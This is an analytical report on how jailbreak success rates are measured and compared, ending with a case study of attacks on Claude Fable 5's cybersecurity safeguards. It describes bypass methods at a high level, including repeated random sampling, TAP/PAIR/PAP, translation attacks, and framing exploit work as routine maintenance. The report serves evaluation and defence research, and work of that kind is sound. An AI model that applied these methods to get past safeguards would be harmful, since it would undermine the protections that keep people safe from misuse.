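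Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difficulty with a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug and 40% of those on the old one are alive after three years, researchers can use these figures to estimate the share of all such patients, including future ones, who would survive three years on each drug. But if they counted survivors after two years on the new drug and three on the old one, the comparison would be unfair, because the patients on the old drug had an extra year in which to die. Adding more patients would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this mismatch.

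An attack success rate is also an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attack succeeds, given the requests the attacker might make, the attacker's resources and limits, and a rule for what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying quantities must be meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. In clinical trials, for example, comparing two-year survival with three-year survival lacks conceptual coherence, and a survival rate based on unreliable death records lacks measurement validity.

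Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains its new model on the requests used in a test, that test no longer measures the same thing for the new model as for the old one. Different procedures can also give comparable results. For example, a test may need different wording in French and English to measure the same thing. Results from people writing prompts by hand can therefore, in principle, be compared with results from an automated search.

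These conditions apply only to rates. A single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whoever found it and however long it took.

### Different requests

Suppose an attack on the cooking assistant obtains cake recipes 10% of the time and ice cream recipes 40% of the time. A tester who asks for each equally often will record a success rate of 25%. If nine out of ten users want cake and the rest want ice cream, the same attack will succeed for them only 13% of the time. Both rates are accurate, but they differ because the tester and the users ask for the two desserts in different proportions.

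Lists of forbidden requests can also include some that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that Chu and colleagues (2024) had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of these requests succeeded without a jailbreak, and in some categories the rate was 80% to 94%. One request in the adult content category is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

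Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks involving political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI banned such uses. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy, they judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something, so a model that answers "yes" hasn't necessarily done it. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the models' political safeguards work.

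Even with well-chosen requests, it is risky to claim that a model is more vulnerable on one subject than another, say on fraud than on malware, because nobody has a common scale of difficulty across subjects. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

### Different numbers of attempts

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model chooses its words. They reported a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But the GCG figure is based on one reply to each request, while the figure for the new attack is based on the most promising of 392 replies, which a scoring program picked from eight replies at each of 49 settings. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, 392 tries give it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

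Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, with 49 replies per request at every setting. The chance that any single reply succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the replies became more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough to produce a success over many attempts.

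They also sent each of the 160 requests, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with its output set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one attempt succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, repeating a request is so effective that any attack that makes many attempts should have to beat it.

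If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 (1 − 0.98^50) and 98% after 200. Two researchers using the same technique can therefore report success rates of 2% and 64% if one allows a single attempt and the other allows 50.

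Real attempts rarely fit this formula, partly because some requests are much harder than others. In each of these invented cases, the average chance of success on one attempt is 2%.

| How the chances are spread | Requests that succeed within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 64% |
| Half have a 4% chance and half have none | 44% |
| One in ten has a 20% chance and the rest have none | 10% |

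Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of unevenness in data from repeated attacks on leading models with 159 requests. Each request on its own behaved as the formula predicts. The average over all requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests with tiny chances of success held it back. For most models, the average roughly followed a power law,

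−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. If b is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the quantity on the left, which is close to the share of requests still unbroken once that share is small.

Schaeffer and colleagues use how the chance of success on a single attempt varies across requests to predict the success rate with more attempts. These predictions depend on the requests that almost never succeed, which are hard to measure in a short test. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law, so forecasts for far more attempts than were tested need checking.

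Repeated attempts are also not independent. An attacker who learns from refusals may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, while someone who pastes in ten versions of the same prompt may fail ten times for the same reason. A developer may also ban the account after several attempts.

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with DeepInception, which uses a nested story. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception could collect only one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

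A fairer report would show the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, not just at the end. Matching the number of attempts still isn't enough to compare experts with software, because an expert may spend ten minutes on a message that a program writes in under a second. A developer deciding which to pay for would learn more from comparing their results for the same money or the same number of hours.

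### Judges that make different mistakes

A judge can wrongly count a harmless reply as a success, or miss a harmful one. If α is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet the success rate calculated from the judge's labels is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The table shows the error rates that produce these figures.

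| | Real successes recognised | Failures wrongly counted | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate by subtracting the share of failures wrongly counted as successes from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the share of successes correctly counted and the share of failures wrongly counted. For model B, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. This requires enough human labels to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and each kind of attack, not just its overall accuracy.

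The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) that had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found an even larger gap with attacks that translate a request into a less common language. Their average success rate across three models was 96.0% when the judge only looked for typical words of refusal, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

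No one kind of judge is always stricter. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attacks 62.7% but DeepInception zero, while the language model gave DeepInception 37.3%. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge is wrong about DeepInception.

This is a particular problem when comparing methods of finding jailbreaks, because each method produces different material. Strings of odd tokens can make a model ramble, and judges sometimes mistake the rambling for a harmful answer. Human testers may obtain an answer in pieces over a long conversation, and a judge that reads only the last reply would miss it. Studies of chat logs often use toxicity tools, which overlook polite answers to dangerous questions. Using the same judge for every method removes one difference between the studies, but that judge will still be wrong more often for some methods than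 for others.

### How instructions affect what testers find

Testers choose their requests partly based on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, detail and the expertise they required. Testers in one exercise were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while those in others were given a named risk and a list of its subtypes.

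To measure the effect, the researchers varied only the instructions in an automated attack. They began with five sets of instructions that companies, a university and AISI had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. For each of these, it wrote one version naming the broad kind of harm, one naming a subtype and one naming a specific example, which made 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each version, and the researchers used PAIR to refine them against five open models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

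| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Success recovered at the most specific level only for attacks aimed at psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, it fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. On the largest target model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% when the instructions specified a narrower harm. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm led the model to refuse. They suggest that examples help because they give the attacker something to imitate, while definitions may make a refusal more likely.

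The evidence on specificity is stronger than the rest, because the researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves. Examples and definitions were each either present or absent in each of the five original sets of instructions. Even with thousands of attacks, the researchers had only five sets to compare when separating the effect of examples from the effects of other differences between the sets.

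The effects are also moderate. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by 1.24. If the success rate were 17%, the first change would raise it to about 21% and the second to about 20%. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. No people took part, so the size of the effect on human testers is still unknown.

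Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't establish the absence of harms that nobody was told to look for. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, but the first goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different weaknesses they revealed. Testers with open instructions also discover things nobody planned for, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

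### Users, who receive no instructions

Ordinary users choose their own goals, so a developer's list of risks doesn't limit what they try. Prompts that circulate online do influence them, as do their guesses about what a model will refuse.

In user observation, researchers choose which conversations to examine after they have taken place. A filter skews the sample towards whatever it detects best, but if the log is complete, another researcher can search it again with a different filter. By contrast, if participants in an expert exercise were never assigned malware, there are no malware attempts to re-examine.

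Developers can also use logs to compare success rates for different kinds of request. Such comparisons are usually unsound, but in logs the users' goals come from actual use. Suppose a developer finds that 8% of users' forbidden requests for sexual content succeeded, compared with 2% of their requests for malware. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this comparison as a description of how often the system fails in real use. It doesn't show that the safeguards against malware are stronger, since the people who asked for malware may have been less persistent.

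A success rate from logs and one from experts therefore measure different things, and neither can be used to correct the other. A developer can, however, use logs to decide how much weight to give each kind of request when averaging the experts' results, as in the example of cake and ice cream. The weighted average estimates how often attacks would succeed if users kept their present goals but attacked as well as the experts.

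### Estimating coverage from overlap

Success rates don't measure how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, so they catch some, mark them, put them back and check what share of a second catch is marked. The smaller that share, the larger the population probably is. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to inspections in which several reviewers look for defects in the same program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on that use.

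Suppose experts find 40 flaws in a model, software finds 30, and 10 of the flaws are the same. (These numbers are invented.) The experts found 10 of the software's 30 flaws, or one in three. If they were equally good at finding all the others, their 40 flaws are a third of the total:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 10 = 120.

Together, the two methods found 60 different flaws, so about 60 of the estimated 120 would remain undiscovered. The estimated total is sensitive to chance. It would be 171 if the methods had found 7 flaws in common, and 92 if they had found 13.

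The tactics that Jiang and colleagues found in two chat logs allow a similar calculation. One log had 2,526 clusters, the other had 3,903, and about 740 were apparently in both. The formula gives a total of roughly 13,300, more than twice the number they found. But the visitors to the two sites had different interests, and the clustering may have split one idea into several. Both would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Popular tactics are more likely than rare ones to appear in both logs, which would make the estimate too low.

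The method works badly when the two searches reach different kinds of flaw. Suppose there are 85 flaws, of which 45 appear only in long conversations, 35 appear only with strings of odd tokens, and 5 can appear either way. Experts who hold conversations can reach 50 of these flaws and find 40. Software that tries odd tokens can reach 40 and finds 30. On average, they would have only about 3 in common, so the formula would give an estimate of (40 × 30) / 3 = 400. A small overlap would normally suggest that many flaws remain undiscovered, but here it is small because the two methods searched in different places.

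An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. If both methods find the same easy flaws, with 25 in common, the estimated total is 48. They have found 45 between them, so the search looks almost complete. But the model could have hundreds of flaws in languages that neither method tried, which the overlap cannot reveal.

Capture-recapture is therefore more suitable for two teams with similar skills and access that search separately for the same kinds of flaw. It estimates how many flaws such teams could eventually find, not the total number in the model.

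Another technique needs only one method. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species and estimates the chance that the next test will reveal one:

chance of something new = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

If 12 tactics each appear only once in 1,000 attacks, the chance that the next attack reveals a new tactic is about 1.2%, so the tester can expect to need around 83 more attacks to find one. This estimate helps the tester decide when to stop, provided the attacker isn't changing its behaviour. But *STADS* limits its guarantee to errors within the testing program's search space, so a program that sends only single messages can stop finding new tactics without having tested any multi-turn conversations.

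Both techniques require researchers to decide when two jailbreaks reveal the same flaw. If the experts count tactics while the software counts prompts, the overlap between their findings is meaningless. Researchers also have to publish which flaws each method found, because totals don't show how many were found by both. Wei and colleagues report that their software found 47 vulnerabilities and three experts found 12 with the same number of queries. Anywhere from none to all of the experts' 12 could be among the 47, so the combined total could be anywhere from 47 to 59. If there was no overlap, the software alone would have missed about a fifth of the total.

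### The cost of a distinct flaw

Cost per attack makes software look almost free. A more useful measure is

cost per distinct confirmed flaw = (attacks + judging + triage) / (number of distinct confirmed flaws).

Triage means removing duplicates, checking that each problem is real and deciding how serious it is. Suppose a program costs $500 to run and produces 200 apparent jailbreaks. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends six minutes on each, which adds $1,200. The reviewer confirms 80, but these are versions of only ten flaws. The cost is $2.50 per apparent jailbreak before review, and $170 per distinct confirmed flaw once the reviewer's pay is included.

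Few studies publish the figures needed for this calculation. Wei and colleagues put the average cost of each vulnerability their software found at about $12.50, or about $590 for all 47. This covers computing and paid access to models, but experts also had to validate the findings. If that took someone on $80 an hour 15 minutes per vulnerability, it would add $20 and more than double the cost. The researchers also estimate that the software saved 3.9 hours of human work per vulnerability, so it may well be cheaper than experts even with validation included. However, the vulnerabilities they looked for included behaviour such as deliberate underperformance, which isn't a jailbreak.

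At the other extreme, Anthropic paid $55,000 in prize money for one universal jailbreak in its 2025 public demonstration. The full cost was higher, because the prizes leave out staff, computing and the participants' unpaid work. Costs are comparable only for flaws of similar severity in similar targets, so comparing this figure with $12.50 would not show whether crowds or programs are better value. One way past a heavily defended system may matter more than hundreds of minor failures in an undefended one.

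When researchers observe users, they don't have to produce the attacks, so almost all the work is in recognising them. Someone would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen chats to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs in 1 of every 10,000, which would take 500 hours at a minute per chat. A classifier can do most of the reading, but the time needed then depends on how many false alarms people have to check and how many real cases the classifier misses.

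### Repeating a result

Even an exact repeat of an experiment can produce a different result, because chat models normally choose their words partly at random. If an attack has a 20% chance of success on each of 100 requests, separate runs will usually have success rates between about 12% and 28%. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to remove this randomness by setting a model to always pick its most likely next token, but it still sometimes gave different answers to the same request. They suspect the cause was splitting the model across several processors and storing its numbers at low precision. Researchers can run each test several times and report the spread.

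Updates to commercial models are harder to deal with, because outsiders may not know about them. When GPT-3.5 changed in November 2023, the success rate of one collection of jailbreaks fell from about 67% to 10%. If one team had tested experts' prompts in October and another had tested automated attacks in December, the difference between their results would mostly have reflected the update. OpenAI has also revised its usage policies several times, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to judge the political requests by the version probably in force at the time of the original study.

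Researchers also withhold material that others would need to compare results, because a working prompt can help people do harm and user logs contain private conversations. Feffer and colleagues found that some teams publish their full instructions, some deliberately withhold them, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. They propose that teams unable to publish their instructions should at least describe them along the 13 dimensions in their review. Feffer and colleagues don't release their own attacks and replies to the public either, but offer them on request to other researchers and to the safety teams of the developers concerned.

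Open-weight models partly solve this problem because anyone can keep a copy that no company can update without their knowledge. A team can then test a new attack years later on exactly the same target. Feffer and colleagues used such models partly because the licences allow attacks. They also asked several companies for permission to test closed models but received no reply.

However, a copy of the weights doesn't preserve the whole experiment. Feffer and colleagues had to compress their largest target to run it, and they don't know how much this changed its behaviour. Their judge was a commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google could change or withdraw. Open-weight models also lack the classifiers and account bans that protect many commercial services, so even a repeatable result may not apply to the products people use.

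Human attackers are the hardest part of a study to repeat, because an expert who has broken a model once knows how to do it again, and a new expert will bring different ideas. Researchers can, however, keep a record of every attempt, including the failures, with the model's full replies and the date. Others can then apply a new judge to the same replies, recalculate success for a smaller number of attempts, or check which flaws two methods both found. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough.

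## Claude Fable 5: one model examined before and after release

Contest entrants, government specialists, security companies and automated attackers all tried to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or a close stand-in for it, in the weeks around the model's release in June 2026. The case shows that testers can reach different conclusions about almost the same safeguards, and that much can depend on who judges whether a jailbreak is serious. It can't show which method works best in general, because it covers only one model.

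Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, but it has extra safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how Fable 5's safeguards work for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. If the two together classify a request as harmful, Fable 5 doesn't answer it, and on most interfaces the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

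### What testers found before release

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks for testers to attempt, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that slightly older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable.

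| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, five seeking a universal one | One difficult task and several simpler ones |
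| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, that figure is an estimate for the public bounty, whose entrants attacked Opus 4.8. That model had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe that was trained on the same data but was not identical. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* instead reported the figure as 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5. If entrants in the private bounty also made about 100 attempts an hour, their 2,000 submissions represent only about 20 hours on Fable 5.

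AISI's specialists made progress within hours, while the much larger public bounty produced almost nothing. This is partly because the bounty counted only completed tasks, while AISI also reported partial progress. By the time of release, AISI had not managed to extract complete long attacks reliably. The working conditions also differed, as bounty entrants couldn't connect their own software directly to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, whereas AISI combined manual and automated methods. AISI warned that its timings don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

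Another outside tester, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none of them. AISI got answers to similar requests within hours by developing its own jailbreak.

The automated test may also overstate the strength of Fable 5's safeguards. The attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and it could rewind the conversation when it was blocked and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. But Anthropic had trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated systems. If those attacks resembled the ones in the test, an unfamiliar attacker might complete more than 5% of the tasks.

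### The Amazon report and the suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the order had arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison's script, which sent the model a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

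The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Their general approach was to present the work as routine maintenance. In the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that the flaws were minor and already known. In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

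Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with other models. It reports that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had worked only on the probably harmless requests that make up the safety margin.

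If this account is accurate, the Amazon researchers obtained nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. Finding easy flaws shows that a request got past the classifiers, but not whether the same technique would have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, though its post describes no attempt to use it on harder targets.

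Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, and a reworded version might still work, as one did against OpenAI's 2023 block. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose request is flagged may still get help. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities.

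The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

There is little independent evidence about the jailbreak. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both this account of CAISI's view and the description of the Amazon report come from Anthropic. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which confirms that a review took place but gives no results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos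 5* comes from an independent research centre, but it assesses how transparent and verifiable the system card is and doesn't test the model.

AISI's findings are the best outside check, since they appear in the system card in the institute's own words. They are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 30 June that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were all minor. Before release, AISI had obtained answers about exploiting vulnerabilities and, in some cases, several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch, or it may have judged that AISI's answers were of little use to an attacker, but it didn't explain this in its post.

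Anthropic later relaxed the restriction that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 match those on Fable 5 except that they permit work on vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic made a similar change for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Much of what counted as a jailbreak in June would therefore be allowed on the later models.

### An automated study across many subjects

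The dispute with the government concerned only cybersecurity, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covered 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, including fraud, misinformation, privacy and child safety. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 in a later round.

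The study used four kinds of attack. TAP and PAIR are adaptive methods. PAP rewrites each request once in a persuasive form, without feedback. The fourth kind applies fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play. Open models without safety training wrote the attacks, so refusals by the attacking models didn't affect the results.

One program scored the replies during each attack. Five models from different companies then reviewed the apparent successes, and an attack counted only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that met this standard.

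| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked. Ciphers were common in the expert jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, but the program applied the same few public transformations to every request. TAP tended to succeed early in its search, with about half of its successes against Fable 5 coming at the first step.

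Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three by this measure, regardless of how many judges had to agree. But it returned no text for nearly 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that did get a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP came mostly from declining to answer, which still protects against misuse because the attacker gets nothing. The two models may also have answered different requests, and if Fable 5 answered mainly the milder ones, the two rates aren't directly comparable. Against PAP, Fable 5 was clearly more resistant even among answered requests, with a success rate of 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

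It is unclear how much of Fable 5's deployed protection the study tested. Franco reached the models through a commercial gateway and describes them as in "hardened configurations", but says the study doesn't model system prompts, output filters or monitoring. The results suggest that some classifiers may have been active. In cybersecurity, where Fable 5 has its strictest safeguards, TAP and PAP together succeeded 0.28% of the time against it, compared with 9.24% against Opus 4.8. If blocked requests had gone to Opus 4.8, as they do on most interfaces, Fable 5's rate would probably have been closer to that model's. The missing replies could be classifier blocks, refusals by the model or both, so they don't show which safeguard worked.

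The software helped mainly by testing for more kinds of harm. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded, a higher rate than either of the other models had in that category. The cybersecurity bounties could not have found this, because they rewarded only findings within their own set of tasks. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%).

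Fable 5.1's higher overall rate suggests that a newer model can be easier to jailbreak. How much easier is uncertain, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and hasn't repeated the Fable 5 tests with that attacker. Franco read a small sample of the confirmed successes, but no person checked them systematically. Some of those replies began by refusing and then supplied the forbidden material, so a judge who read only the opening would have missed them.

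### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

A success rate counts every jailbreak equally, and the suspension showed how much a developer and a government could disagree about what one finding meant. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to work with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score severity and a shared playbook for responding. In early July, Anthropic published what it calls an early draft of the scale and asked for criticism. The draft covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

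The draft uses four criteria, and different methods of finding jailbreaks are suited to providing the evidence for each.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output helps even experts do what existing tools can't | Specialists comparing the output with that of weaker models and other tools |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Automated tests of the same technique on many tasks |
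| Ease of weaponization | A person who has the technique needs little skill and few retries | Experiments with novices, and records of failed attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Forums and chat logs, and the time experts needed to find it |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level and may then raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

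Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have given an attacker something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding, which took Fable 5 offline, would also show no capability gain. It would therefore be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon and other partners. Scoring jailbreaks by capability gain is still reasonable, since blocking one model does little good if a dozen others will do the same thing. But the score depends on what the finder happened to demonstrate. A technique tried only on easy flaws could score zero and still work on hard ones, so an assessor needs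 to test it on difficult flaws before finishing the assessment.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. A flaw in one version of a program usually behaves the same way in every test, but jailbreaks often work only some of the time. Two assessors could therefore disagree about ease of weaponization just because one made more attempts.

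A large automated test may not be enough to score a jailbreak's breadth. Franco's study covered thousands of goals, but TAP, PAIR and PAP wrote new prompts for each one. To score a particular jailbreak, someone would have to take the technique that worked on one goal and try it on the others.

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting new cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers, it pays nothing, but people can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. These terms could help show whether a technique works on several companies' models. Without payment, though, professionals have little financial reason to spend days searching, and the programme doesn't cover other subjects, such as biological weapons.

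The evidence on Fable 5 is weakest for the last two criteria. The Amazon researchers, AISI and Trajectory Labs are all specialists, so their results don't show whether an ordinary user could find or apply the same techniques. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, but that figure includes harmless requests and leaves out any jailbreaks the classifiers missed. The company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks, so it could look for users who had found the Amazon approach on their own. Some programmers may have used it by accident, since it resembles routine maintenance.
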